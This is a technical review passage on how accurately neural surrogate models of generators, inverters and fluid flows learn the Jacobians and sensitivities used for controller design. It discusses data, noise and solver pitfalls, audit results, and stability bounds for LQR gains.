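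Ordinary training favours smooth functions to some extent. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that networks tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a function first. The ripple is therefore a worst case, and broader errors with gentler slopes are more likely. Still, experiments suggest that fitting trajectories leaves real errors in the Jacobian. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024), neural ODEs trained on mean squared error produced atypical orbits of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model. Training that also matched Jacobians brought the distribution of the orbits closer to the true one. In *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026), neural ODEs trained on longer segments had smaller Jacobian errors.

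### Inputs that hardly vary

Al-Janahi and colleagues trained a neural ODE on the equation x' = −3x + u, with u constant at 1 in one run and at 2 in the other. The model matched both runs but was clearly wrong at u = 3 and u = 4. To see how this can happen, consider the model

x' = −3x + u + c (u − 1)(u − 2)

At u = 1 and u = 2, the model agrees exactly with the true equation, whatever the value of c. But its derivative with respect to u is 1 − c at u = 1 and 1 + c at u = 2, while the true derivative is 1 everywhere. With c = 1, the input seems to have no effect near u = 1 and twice its real effect near u = 2. With the same c, the model's state at u = 4 settles at 10/3 instead of 4/3.

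If all the data come from u = 1, the model x' = −3x + 1 + b(u − 1) fits them for every b, including negative values, so the data don't even determine whether increasing u raises or lowers x'.

A single run at u = 1.5 would expose the error, but more runs at u = 1 and u = 2 would not. Control engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough for the data to determine all of a model's parameters. Even years of records lack this variation if the plant's voltage set-point never changed, so they contain no information about the effect of changing it.

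The spacing of the inputs also matters. If a model fits the data to within ε at two inputs a distance h apart, the slope between them can be wrong by up to 2ε/h. Al-Janahi and colleagues trained a standard neural ODE on a damped oscillator at u = 5 and u = 5.1, so the slope could be wrong by up to 20ε, and the learned sensitivities were badly wrong. Wider spacing reduces this error but still allows curvature between the inputs, as in the example with c. Kang and colleagues trained the neural ODE behind their LQR gain at four mechanical powers, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which seems a reasonable compromise for a system that is exactly linear in its input.

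### Data recorded under feedback

A controller varies the input, but it ties the input to the state. Suppose engineers record data from x' = −3x + u while a controller sets u = −2x. Every sample satisfies x' = −5x. The model x' = −7x − u fits these data perfectly, although its input acts in the wrong direction. A designer who trusts this model might choose u = 4x, which gives a fast decay on the model, x' = −11x. On the real system, the same controller gives x' = −3x + 4x = x, and the state grows without limit.

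The example generator has the same problem. Under the LQR controller with K = (9.608, 3.622), its data determine the bottom row of A − BK, which is (−50.04, −18.61). These two numbers aren't enough to determine the three unknowns, which are the two physical entries of A and the one in B.

More data from the same controller would not separate them. Engineers can instead add an independent test signal r, so that u = −2x + r, or record data with several different gains. Switching the controller off would also work, but it is often unsafe, and impossible if the system is unstable without control.

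Measurement noise adds another problem because the controller reacts to the noisy measurement, which makes the input correlated with the noise. Fitting recorded outputs directly to recorded inputs can then miss the true system even with infinite data, according to *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025). In an extreme case, suppose the state x barely moves while the sensor's reading y drifts slowly. The controller sets u = −2y, so the best fit to the data is y = −u/2, which is just the controller's equation rearranged. The true system settles at x = u/3, so the fitted slope has the wrong sign.

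For linear systems, direct fitting recovers the true system if the engineer has an accurate model of the noise. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a noise model by treating the test signal r as the input and using the known controller to infer the system. This method handles both unstable systems and noise correlated with the input, but it is harder to apply when a manufacturer keeps the controller secret.

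Many loads also create feedback that nobody designed, because their demand both depends on the voltage and affects it. Everyday measurements of a load therefore come from a closed loop. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) concludes that the resulting bias in the load model is small if the input is persistently exciting and either the noise model is suitable or feedback contributes little to the input. Inverters on a weak grid presumably pose the same difficulty, because their current affects the voltage they respond to.

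### Damping under noise

Some quantities matter a lot for control but have little effect on the trajectory. Kang and colleagues used their differentiable physics model to estimate inertia (M) and damping (D) for a lightly damped version of the generator (M = 0.1, D = 0.01). With 5% measurement noise, the error was about 0.16% for inertia and 23% for damping. They attribute the difference to damping's weaker effect on the motion.

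A short calculation shows how weak that influence is. Near the equilibrium, the deviation in angle is roughly proportional to

e^(−Dt/2M) cos(ω_n t)

Raising the inertia M by 1% lowers ω_n by 0.5%, which shifts the phase of the swing by 0.005 ω_n t. Raising the damping D by 1% changes the decay exponent by 0.005 Dt/M. The ratio of the second effect to the first is D/(M ω_n), which equals 2ζ. For these settings the damping ratio ζ is about 0.017, so a given percentage change in damping changes the trajectory about 1/29 as much as the same percentage change in inertia. Damping is therefore hardest to estimate, in relative terms, in the poorly damped systems that most need a controller.

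The errors that Kang and colleagues measured differ by a factor of 145, so the factor of 29 explains only part of the difference. They trained on segments of at most 60 time steps, a little over half a swing, and presumably started each segment from a noisy measurement. A PINN estimated the damping to within 2.4% at the same noise level. This suggests the data contained more information about damping than the first method extracted, although Kang and colleagues suspect the network partly compensated for the noise by distorting its internal representation.

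More data of the same kind does help here. If the noise is independent from sample to sample, averaging reduces the error roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it from 23% to 2.3% would take about a hundred times as many. Larger disturbances and longer recordings of each swing are more efficient, because they make the decay easier to distinguish from the noise. None of these removes a constant sensor bias, which Kang and colleagues list among the features of real measurements that their noise model omits.

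### Fast states that have settled

Inverter controls contain states that settle within milliseconds, while grid sensors often record only tens of samples per second. Suppose a command u reaches a slow state x through two fast lags of 2 milliseconds each:

0.002 z₁' = u − z₁

0.002 z₂' = z₁ − z₂

x' = −x + z₂

If u changes and then stays constant, z₂ is within 0.05% of u after 20 milliseconds. Data sampled every 20 milliseconds therefore fit the simpler model x' = −x + u almost perfectly. The lags delay x slightly, but this changes x by at most 0.4% of the step size, which ordinary measurement noise can hide.

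The difference matters when the controller is fast. With u = −Kx, the simple model is stable for every positive K, but the real system becomes unstable once K exceeds about 1,000, because the controller then acts faster than the system can respond through its lags.

Fast oscillations can disappear from sampled data altogether. Zhu and colleagues give the example

p' = 1

q' = sin(2πp/h + b)

where h is the time between samples. The oscillation completes exactly one cycle per sample, so q has the same value every time, whatever b is. Yet the derivative of q' with respect to p can be as large as 2π/h, or 314 for samples 20 milliseconds apart. A model in which q never changes would fit the data exactly and have a derivative of zero.

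A longer recording at the same rate would not capture either effect. Engineers need faster sampling that starts before the fast states settle, which EMT simulations can provide. Alternatively, they can use the slow model only for controllers that act much more slowly than the missing states.

### Solver errors that the network absorbs

A neural ODE learns through a numerical solver, which makes errors of its own. Training can hide them by changing the vector field until the solver's output matches the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that training then approaches a modified equation instead of the true one. For Euler's method, which steps from x to x + h f(x), the modified vector field begins

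f_h = f + (h/2) f' f + …

where f' is the Jacobian. For a linear system this turns A into approximately A + (h/2) A². With steps of 0.1 seconds, the matrix of the example generator becomes

[−0.1, 0.975; −1.95, −0.5875]

The top-left entry should be zero. The real part of the surrogate's eigenvalues is about −0.34 instead of −0.25, so its oscillation decays too fast. Its damping ratio is about 0.24 instead of 0.18, even though its predictions at every training time are perfect with the solver and step used in training.

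This error can make an unstable system look stable. If the generator's oscillation had about the same frequency but grew slowly, with an eigenvalue whose real part was +0.05, the modified equation's eigenvalue would have a real part of about −0.05.

Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, observed such a failure in an undamped oscillator, x' = y and y' = −x. They trained a linear network, which can represent these equations exactly, with Euler steps of 0.1. It predicted well at that step size, but its error rose sharply at smaller steps, which should make a solver more accurate. The modified equation accounts for this, since it gives the oscillator a false decay rate of about 0.05. The same network trained with RK4, a fourth-order method, did not have this problem.

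Repeating predictions with smaller steps is therefore a check that takes little compute. A model that passes has learned some continuous motion, but Krishnapriyan and colleagues stress that it may not be the true one. They also found the problem in a method that doesn't use neural networks.

Training with Euler steps can also have more than one solution. Zhu and colleagues show that if the solver takes two steps of size h per sample, x' = λx and x' = (−2/h − λ)x give identical predictions. With h = 0.1, slopes of −3 and −17 therefore have the same training loss.

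A more accurate solver or smaller steps within each sampling interval can reduce these errors. More trajectories at the same sampling interval don't remove them if the solver stays the same. For a method of order p with step size h, the solver's contribution to the error in the vector field shrinks in proportion to h^p. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this on a pendulum, measuring orders of 1.01 for Euler's method and 1.97 for a second-order method.

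### Accurate networks exist, but training may not find them

Neural networks can represent derivatives, so these problems have other causes. Hornik proved that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate a smooth function and its derivatives together as closely as desired. *Dimension reduction for derivative-informed operator learning* (2025) restates the theorem, which requires a non-constant activation function with bounded values and derivatives. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) extends the result to ReLU networks for first derivatives, and *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* (2021) gives explicit error bounds for networks with two hidden layers.

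For standard activation functions, the known results require larger networks as the desired accuracy increases. Li and colleagues remove this requirement with a special activation function. With it, a network of width at most 4,608 and depth at most 11 could approximate a function with three inputs, such as the generator's acceleration, and its first derivatives to any desired accuracy.

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they construct them using information that isn't available in training. The tanh proof, for example, divides the domain into small cubes, approximates the function in each by a Taylor polynomial and builds a network that approximates those polynomials. A Taylor polynomial contains the function's derivatives, which the surrogate is supposed to learn. Training uses only a finite set of trajectories, and the usual loss gives the same value for two networks that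 fit them equally well but have different derivatives.

In *Operator Surrogates*, Schwab, Westermann and Zech (2026) treat approximation as a separate question from optimisation, generalisation and the number of samples required. They also note that theorems on how fast the error shrinks typically assume weights of infinite precision, which no computer provides. The linear network of Krishnapriyan and colleagues shows that training can miss a solution the network is able to represent, since the correct answer consisted of just four weights and training with Euler's method still did not find it.

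Adding a derivative term to the loss penalizes wrong slopes even when the predicted values are right. Westermann, Huber and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* that this consistently improved accuracy for a given amount of data. However, it requires true derivatives that can be obtained with reasonable effort.

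## How accurate have learned sensitivities been when someone measured them?

Few grid studies have compared a surrogate's derivatives with the true ones, and the results vary widely. A neural ODE of the example generator had errors of 3–4% in A and B. For an inverter with 13 states, neural models that predicted trajectories acceptably had unstable eigenvalues that the inverter does not have. The most careful measurements come from fluid dynamics, where one surrogate predicted its objective almost perfectly, but the controller designed with it performed worse than no control.

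### A neural ODE of the example generator

Kang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They simulated the generator without noise at four constant mechanical powers, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and recorded the state every 0.02 seconds. They trained a neural ODE with about 51,000 weights on the first ten seconds of each run, in segments of 0.2 seconds. Then they differentiated the network at the equilibrium for P_m = 0.3. The true matrices, as calculated earlier, are

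A = [0, 1; −2, −0.5]

B = [0; 5]

and the learned ones are

Â = [−0.0071, 1.0320; −2.0651, −0.5164]

B̂ = [0.0186; 5.1950]

The relative error is 3.26% for A and 3.92% for B. (Both figures use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.)

The top rows contain physically impossible values. The rotor's speed is by definition the rate of change of its angle, so these entries have to be 0, 1 and 0. In the learned model, the angle's rate of change is 3.2% higher than the speed, and extra mechanical power moves the angle before the rotor speeds up.

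The four large entries are all too big, by about 3.2% in A and 3.9% in B. Because these errors are similar, the learned generator behaves almost like the real one with its response sped up by 3%. Its eigenvalues are −0.262 ± 1.44i instead of −0.25 ± 1.39i. Its damping ratio is nearly right (0.179 instead of 0.177), and so is the eventual change in angle per unit of mechanical power (2.52 instead of 2.5), because neither depends on the speed of the response.

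The LQR gain computed from the learned matrices is (9.611, 3.585), compared with the ideal (9.608, 3.622), an error of 0.36%. The error is small largely because multiplying A and B by the same factor leaves the LQR gain unchanged. Kang and colleagues present the small error as an observation about this example, not as a general property of LQR.

They also tested the controller in simulation, raising the mechanical power by 0.1 for one second before switching the controller on. The generator then returned to equilibrium in about 1.7 seconds. Without control, the swing would take about 12 seconds to shrink to 5% of its size. With the learned gain, the true linearised system has eigenvalues of −3.31 and −15.11, close to the ideal design's −3.26 and −15.35.

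This is close to the easiest possible test. The system has two states, both measured without noise, and a smooth vector field that is exactly linear in the input. The power of 0.3 was also a training input. A swing shrinks to about 8% of its initial size in ten seconds, so the training run at 0.3 ends near the point where Kang and colleagues evaluated the derivatives. They give no matrices for powers between the training inputs, such as 0.35, or outside their range, such as 0.5.

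They also give only one set of matrices, so it's unclear how much the error would vary if they trained the network again. In their prediction experiments, which they repeated with ten random seeds, the worst run had two to three times the error of the best.

### Light damping and noise

Those prediction experiments covered harder conditions. Kang and colleagues simulated a well-damped generator (damping ratio about 0.38) and the lightly damped one from their noise experiments (about 0.017). They trained on the first ten seconds and tested on twenty. The PINN learned only from the equation and the starting state. The average relative errors were:

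| Generator | Model | Noise | Error in angle | Error in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well damped | Neural ODE | none | 0.46% | 2.0% |
| Well damped | PINN | none | 2.1% | 13% |
| Well damped | Neural ODE | 5% | 3.4% | 19% |
| Lightly damped | Neural ODE | none | 4.3% | 12% |
| Lightly damped | PINN | none | 27% | 120% |
| Lightly damped | Neural ODE | 5% | 11% | 29% |

An error of 120% is larger than the error from predicting a speed of zero throughout. Most of the PINN's error came after the first ten seconds, because it had learned a curve for those ten seconds and not a rule for continuing it.

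The neural ODE did much better, but its speed error on the lightly damped generator was still about six times that on the well-damped one. We can't infer the error in A from this speed error, because a small error in frequency adds up over many swings, and Kang and colleagues didn't report the Jacobians of these models. We therefore can't infer much from the 3–4% figure about noisy data or poorly damped generators.

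One test used a controller based on noisy data and the differentiable physics model, whose damping estimate was off by 23% on average at 5% noise. In this test, the model estimated inertia at 0.1003 (true value 0.1) and damping at 0.0124 (true value 0.01). The resulting trajectories differed from the ideal controller's by 0.32% in angle and 2.8% in speed.

This test was insensitive to the damping error, so it does not show that a large one is harmless. Solving the Riccati equation gives a gain of (9.171, 3.430) with the true values and (9.171, 3.429) with the estimates. The controller adds over 300 times as much damping as the generator has, so the generator's damping hardly affects the design. If the design penalized control effort heavily enough, the gain on speed would be roughly inversely proportional to the damping, and most of the 24% error would carry over to that gain.

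With gains this similar, two simulations of the same generator would be almost identical. The reported 2.8% difference suggests that Kang and colleagues ran the second controller on the estimated model instead of the true generator. The estimated damping would then account for most of the difference, because the rotor swings freely for three seconds between the end of the disturbance and the start of control.

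### Good predictions and bad gradients in fluid flow

Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, studied much larger systems, in which controllers act on flowing fluids, for example by rotating a cylinder in a stream to reduce drag. They trained a surrogate of the flow and improved the controller using the surrogate's action gradient, which is the derivative of the predicted objective with respect to the control action. Tuning a grid controller by gradient descent on a surrogate relies on the same kind of derivative.

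Before they trust a surrogate, they compare its action gradient with one from the full flow solver. For each actuator i they run the solver twice from the same state x, with the action a shifted slightly up and slightly down:

g_i = [J(x, a + ε e_i) − J(x, a − ε e_i)] / 2ε

J is the objective accumulated over a short horizon, and e_i is the unit vector for actuator i. They make this comparison at states kept out of the surrogate's training and call it an audit. A surrogate passes if it meets three thresholds, which they fix in advance:

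- The correlation between the two gradients, over all states and actuators together, is at least 0.70.
- The two gradients have the same sign in at least 70% of cases.
- The median actuator has a correlation of at least 0.50 across states.

The thresholds are empirical, and Kong and Fresca know of no theory that links them to a controller's performance. But moving the first threshold anywhere between 0.50 and 0.90 would not have changed any of their decisions, and halving or doubling ε had almost no effect in the two systems where they tried it.

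The audit checks only the direction of the surrogate's gradient. A small enough step along that gradient improves the true objective whenever the angle θ between it and the true gradient is less than 90 degrees. In theory, the guaranteed improvement is cos²θ times that for the true gradient, so a cosine of 0.70 guarantees about half as much. A surrogate whose gradients were all twice the correct size would still have a perfect correlation. This error is acceptable for gradient descent, where the designer can choose a smaller step, but LQR uses the actual sizes of A and B, so an audit for LQR would also have to check sizes.

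| System and surrogate | Overall correlation | Same sign | Median actuator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cylinder | 0.996 | 100% | one actuator only | pass |
| Three cylinders, forces only | 0.459 | 61% | 0.51 | fail |
| Three cylinders, full flow field, new states | 0.936 | 94% | 0.64 | pass |
| Two-dimensional turbulence | 0.53 | 55% | −0.34 | fail |
| Chaotic equation, fixed action | 0.979 | 95% | 0.89 | pass |
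| Chaotic equation, weaker forcing, actions of a deployed controller | 0.049 | 50% | −0.31 | fail |

The three-cylinder case shows most clearly that a surrogate can predict well and still have inaccurate sensitivities. The first surrogate received nine numbers, the lift, drag and actuator value of each cylinder. It predicted the objective with a correlation of 0.9996, as expected, since the objective is calculated from the same forces. But the correlation for the action gradient was only 0.459, because the response to a rotation depends on the wake behind the cylinders, which the nine numbers don't describe. A second surrogate, which received the whole flow field, passed the gradient test.

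To test whether the difference mattered, Kong and Fresca then fitted a simple feedback law of the same form to each surrogate's gradient and ran both laws in the full solver. The law from the surrogate that passed reduced the objective by 16.04%, while the law from the rejected one increased it by 18.04%. This is the strongest evidence from these experiments that a derivative error can ruin a controller even when the surrogate's predictions are excellent. A comparable case in a power grid would be a surrogate given an inverter's terminal voltage and current but not its controller's internal states.

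An accurate gradient did not guarantee a good controller either. For the single cylinder, the surrogate's gradient had a correlation of 0.996 with the true one, and a simple law fitted to the surrogate's gradient lowered the objective by 3.83%. But when Kong and Fresca trained a neural controller through the surrogate from a different starting point, without holding it near that law, the objective ended up 0.52% higher than with no control, even using the best of eight training iterations in each run. At the final iterations, it was 1.25% higher. The optimiser had moved to controllers that rotated the cylinder at the wrong moments of the vortex cycle. When training started from the simple law and held the controller near it for the first part, the objective fell by 3.33%.

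A network can pass an audit around one action and still give poor sensitivities around others, as happened with the chaotic system. This system is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional model of chaos, here with eight actuators. At the weaker of two forcing levels, Kong and Fresca trained a network to predict the action gradient directly, and it passed the audit around a fixed reference action. They then used it to build two controllers and repeated the audit around the actions these controllers applied. The correlations were 0.049 and −0.018, and the controllers' accumulated objective, which they were meant to minimize, was more than six times that of a controller trained by reinforcement learning on the solver.

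A controller can fail the audit and still perform well. Kong and Fresca built a third controller at the stronger forcing and then moved it to the weaker one, where it had a gradient correlation of −0.005 around its own actions. Once they filtered the sensor noise, its cost came within about 4% of the reinforcement learning controller's. They tested and rejected one explanation, and the mechanism remains unclear.

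The comparison by Kang and colleagues is similar to checking the sensitivities at a single reference action. For a grid controller that moves a plant to other power levels, they would need to be checked at more points.

### Set-point sensitivity of an inverter

Grid operators often control an inverter by changing its power set-point. *A Unified Approach for Learning the Dynamics of Power System Generators* tests whether a recurrent neural network, which predicts each time step from earlier ones, can also predict how the inverter's frequency responds to such a change. The researchers ran electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulations of 200 faults on a five-bus grid with one conventional generator and one grid-forming inverter, which sets its own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's. They kept 10% of the faults for testing and calculated the true sensitivity using finite differences.

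Errors here are divided by the size of the true signal, so a prediction of zero has an error of exactly 1. When the new network predicted whole trajectories from the starting conditions, its error was 0.11 for the inverter's frequency and 0.31 for its voltage. Its error for the sensitivity was 1.16, compared with 2.03 for an ordinary recurrent network. By this measure, both networks did worse than assuming that the set-point has no effect.

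The paper nevertheless describes the predicted and simulated sensitivities as "very similar", based on plotted trajectories. It also notes that the predicted curves are not smooth. A curve with roughly the right shape can score above 1 if it is jagged enough or slightly delayed, so the score and the description may be compatible. But a controller that used the sensitivity at each moment would also react to the jagged parts.

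There are at least two plausible causes. The set-point may hardly have varied in the training scenarios, which the study describes as differing in where the fault occurs and how long it lasts. The formula for the sensitivity may also be incomplete. As written, it includes the set-point's influence through the network's latest four inputs, which cover 0.04 seconds, but not its influence through earlier states that it has already changed. The simulated sensitivity includes this accumulated effect, which is the term (∂f/∂x) s in the equation for trajectory sensitivities.

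### Eigenvalues of a learned inverter

In *Discovering Unknown Inverter Governing Equations via Physics-Informed Sparse Machine Learning*, Zheng, Batta and colleagues (2026) checked the eigenvalues of learned models of a 500 kVA grid-forming inverter. They simulated its power circuit on real-time hardware and recorded noisy measurements at 10,000 samples per second. The voltage sags and phase jumps in the training data excited both the fast and slow parts of the controls.

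The study compared a plain neural ODE, two versions of sparse regression, and a hybrid. Sparse regression writes the vector field as a weighted sum of a few terms from a list of candidates. The hybrid adds a neural network that learns whatever the sum leaves out. With 12 training trajectories, the neural ODE's error was 6.5% under conditions like those in training and 105% after a deep voltage sag to 0.4 per unit. The hybrid's errors were 0.59% and 1.9%.

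Zheng and colleagues then linearised the models at a grid voltage of 0.8 per unit, within the training range. For this test they gave the neural ODE 64 trajectories. The true eigenvalues all have negative real parts, but the neural ODE, the better of the two sparse regressions and the basic hybrid each had several with positive real parts. Zheng and colleagues had considered the trajectories from all three models acceptable. An engineer who relied on these models would conclude that a stable inverter was unstable.

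Zheng and colleagues measured the overall error with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the learned eigenvalues would have to move, on average, to match the true ones. (A note to their table describes it as a distance between trajectories, but the discussion is about eigenvalues.) The distance was 168 for the neural ODE and 76 for the basic hybrid, and it fell to 0.22 when they added derivative training to the hybrid. For comparison, the filter in the inverter's power measurement has a cut-off of about 31 radians per second, so an average error of 76 is large enough to move slow eigenvalues across the stability boundary.

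Zheng and colleagues report that the basic hybrid reconstructed trajectories better than the other methods, but its eigenvalues were hardly more accurate. They didn't test a truly unstable inverter, so their results don't show how often a learned model would miss a real instability, which would be the more dangerous mistake.

The large contrast with the generator isn't surprising. The inverter has 13 states, some of which respond thousands of times faster than a rotor swing, and the data contain noise. The inverter is also much closer to the equipment engineers want surrogates for.

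### Learning the impedance directly

Some studies avoid differentiating a network by training it on measured derivatives. An inverter's admittance is the change in its current per unit of a small sinusoidal change in voltage, at each frequency. Impedance is the inverse. If the voltage affects the current only through the inverter's states, the admittance is

Y(s) = C (sI − A)⁻¹ B

where s is i times the frequency in radians per second and the matrix C converts the state into the current. Here B describes the effect of voltage on the states. When a network's output is the admittance, an ordinary test of its predictions is also a test of a derivative.

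*Self-Adaptive Active Damping Method for Stability Enhancement of Systems With Black-Box Inverters* (2024) trains a network to predict the real and imaginary parts of an inverter's admittance from the frequency and the inverter's voltage and current. The training data come from small disturbances injected into an EMT simulation of the inverter. The paper describes the differences between predicted and measured admittances as very small.

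Accuracy matters most near a resonance. If the mechanical power of the example generator oscillates at the generator's natural frequency, √2 radians per second, the angle lags the power by exactly 90 degrees. With the matrices learned by Kang and colleagues, the lag is only about 79 degrees, although the size of the response is within 1% of the true value. The 3% error in A thus produces a phase error of about 11 degrees, which a designer working with phase margins (the extra delay a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable) would have to take into account. With less damping, the same shift in natural frequency would cause a larger phase error.

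Admittance can also be checked against eigenvalues. *A Physics-Informed Neural Network for Small-Signal Stability in Multi-Inverter Power Systems* (2026) uses a matrix of admittances for a whole network of inverters. All its entries become infinite at the same values of s, which are the system's eigenvalues. An engineer can therefore compare a learned matrix with known oscillations without access to the inverters' internal states.

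The main weakness is the limited range of operating conditions in the training data. Cecati and colleagues point out that such networks learn from data collected around stable operating points and assume an equilibrium exists. Measuring impedance by injecting small disturbances also requires the system to stay near its operating point. The data are therefore likely to be thinnest beyond the stability limit. An impedance model also can't describe the large swing after a fault.

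### Grid studies that report only trajectories

Most grid studies of neural ODEs don't report derivative errors, even when control is the goal. Kang and colleagues say this of three earlier studies, including those by Xiao and colleagues and by Aslami and colleagues. Wolf and Hans set out to learn models suitable for designing controllers, and their experiment is otherwise thorough, but *Identification of Power Systems with Droop-Controlled Units Using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2024) doesn't report derivative errors either. Droop control lowers a unit's frequency as its power output rises, so that several units share the load.

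Wolf and Hans simulated a four-node grid with two conventional generators and two batteries, which together have 11 states and 8 inputs (the voltage and frequency set-points). They trained each model on a single 50-second run in which the set-points changed every five seconds, then tested it on 1,000 other runs. The networks that worked best were small, with two hidden layers of 12 or 13 neurons each.

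Sparse regression predicted all the states more accurately than the neural ODEs. But Wolf and Hans had given it the exact terms that occur in the true equations, and they call the comparison "almost unfair". It would lose this advantage on an inverter with secret controls. With a larger list of simpler terms, it didn't produce a good model.

The trajectory errors don't show how well either method learned the effect of each input. Varying all the set-points was a good choice, but ten steps provide only about ten different combinations, barely enough to separate eight linear effects and a constant. Wolf and Hans also found that a neural ODE trained with Euler's method in 10-millisecond steps predicted about as well as those trained with more accurate solvers, and they suggest that the model had adapted to its solver. For a battery's power filter with a decay rate of 3.33 per second, this adaptation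 would cause only a small error, giving a learned rate of about 3.28.

Industry is beginning to ask related questions. *An Evaluation of Black-Box IBR Modeling Methods*, by Matic for GE Vernova, compares two kinds of neural model using EMT data from an inverter with more complicated controls than earlier studies typically used. It also analyzes how the choice of accuracy measure in training affects predictions of the inverter's stability during faults. The conference abstract gives no results for this analysis and doesn't mention derivative errors.

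Qu and colleagues compute the Jacobian of their inverter surrogate, J, during training, but they don't compare it with the inverter's true Jacobian. They use it to discourage predictions from growing without limit, by penalising the model when the largest eigenvalue of I + Δt J exceeds 1 in absolute value, where Δt is the simulation's time step. A stable model would receive no penalty even if its damping were wrong. The penalty would also apply to an accurate model of an inverter with a growing oscillation.

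In simulation studies, the missing check on learned sensitivities would usually take little effort. Wolf and Hans wrote down the full equations of their grid, so they could have differentiated them and compared the result with the network's derivatives, as Kang and colleagues did for one generator. When the reference is an EMT model with hidden code, the check requires extra simulations. Kong and Fresca needed two solver runs for each state and actuator. Even counting these runs, their method used fewer solver steps than reinforcement learning in all the systems they tested, although they could count only part of the computation for the turbulence case.

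## How much Jacobian error can a feedback loop tolerate?

A feedback loop's tolerance depends more on where the error is than on its size. The example generator would stay stable with the gain that Kang and colleagues computed from their neural ODE even if the true entry in B were 1, 50 or any other positive number instead of 5. But a controller designed from perfect values of A and B can still fail if the model omits the turbine's half-second response lag. Control theory has general tests for how much error is safe, but they often reject controllers that work.

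### From the learned loop to the real one

A designer with a surrogate can compute the learned closed loop, M̂ = Â − B̂K, and check that its eigenvalues have negative real parts. The real closed loop is M = A − BK. With ΔA = A − Â and ΔB = B − B̂, the difference between the two loops is

E = M − M̂ = ΔA − ΔB K

Let ‖X‖ be the largest factor by which a matrix X can stretch a vector. Then

‖E‖ ≤ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖ΔB‖ ‖K‖

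A large gain therefore magnifies errors in B, while errors in A enter at their own size.

The real loop has an eigenvalue iω on the imaginary axis, the border of instability, only if the matrix iωI − M has no inverse. This matrix factors into

iωI − M = (iωI − M̂) (I − (iωI − M̂)⁻¹ E)

The inverse on the right, (iωI − M̂)⁻¹, is the resolvent. It describes how strongly the learned loop responds to a disturbance that oscillates at ω radians per second. Let c be its largest norm over all frequencies. If c‖E‖ is less than 1, the last factor always has an inverse, so no eigenvalue can lie on the border. The same holds for any smaller error. If the error grew gradually from zero to E, the eigenvalues would move continuously from their stable starting points and never reach the border. The real loop is therefore stable whenever

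‖ΔA‖ + ‖ΔB‖ ‖K‖ < 1/c

*A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations* (Newton, Balzano and Seiler, 2026) proves a similar result for discrete-time systems, which advance in steps and are stable when all eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle. It allows only half as much error, and this tighter limit also ensures that the norm of the real loop's resolvent is at most 2c.

For the generator, the learned matrices and the gain K = (9.611, 3.585) give

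M̂ = [−0.186, 0.965; −51.99, −19.14]

with eigenvalues −3.37 and −15.96. The resolvent is largest at zero frequency, where c = 1.03, so the test allows a total error of 0.97. The actual errors are ‖ΔA‖ = 0.067 and ‖ΔB‖ = 0.196, and the norm of K is 10.26. The total is 0.067 + 0.196 × 10.26 = 2.08, more than twice the limit. To pass, the error in B would have to be below about 0.09, or 1.8% of B.

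Yet the real loop is stable, with eigenvalues of −3.31 and −15.11. The true norm of E is also about 2.08, so the estimate didn't cause the test to fail. The test fails because it allows for every error of that size, including physically impossible ones. The smallest error that would destabilise the learned loop mainly changes the top row of M̂, from (−0.186, 0.965) to about (0.15, 0.05). The changed row would describe a generator whose angle hardly responds to its speed, but in a real generator the top row of M is always (0, 1).

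With that row fixed, the eigenvalues of the real loop are the roots of

λ² + (0.5 + 3.585 b) λ + (2 + 9.611 b) = 0

where b is the true entry in B. Both coefficients are positive for every positive b, so the loop is always stable. The gain would even stabilise the generator's other equilibrium, where the −2 in A becomes +2. The wrong sign would be disastrous, however. With b = −5, one eigenvalue is about +20, and a deviation would double every 0.035 seconds. Training data with a nearly constant input can leave exactly this sign undetermined.

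The outcome of the test also depends on the units. A norm combines angles and speeds as if they were comparable, and the choice of 1 radian per second as the unit of speed is arbitrary. With a unit of 5 radians per second, the total error becomes 1.04 and the limit rises to 2.42, so the same loop passes easily. A designer should therefore try several scalings before using this test to reject a controller. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, point to methods based on the structured singular value, which account for where errors can occur. These methods are much less conservative, but exact calculations are intractable for large problems, so engineers use approximations.

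### Why the generator's gain barely changed

The neural ODE's errors of 3–4% in A and B changed the LQR gain by only 0.36%. Kang and colleagues left open why this happened. For a system this small, the Riccati equation gives an explicit answer. Write the matrices as

A = [0, 1; −a, −d]

B = [0; b]

and let q₁ and q₂ be the prices of deviations in angle and speed. The two gains are then

K₁ = −a/b + √((a/b)² + q₁/R)

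K₂ = −d/b + √((d/b)² + q₂/R + 2K₁/b)

The true values are a = 2, d = 0.5 and b = 5, so a/b is 0.4, while q₁/R is 100. This gives K₁ = −0.4 + √100.16 = 9.608. The designer's weights alone would give √100 = 10, so the physical system changes the gain by only about 4%. In the learned matrices, a is 3.3% too large and b is 3.9% too large, so their ratio is still 0.398. If the network had made no other errors, K₁ would have been 9.610.

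The gain on speed, K₂, behaves similarly. The weight ratio q₂/R contributes 10 of the 13.85 under the square root, and 2K₁/b contributes 3.84. The learned b is too large, which lowers the second term, but the learned model's angle also moves 3.2% too fast for a given speed, which raises it. Together, these errors change K₂ only from 3.622 to 3.619.

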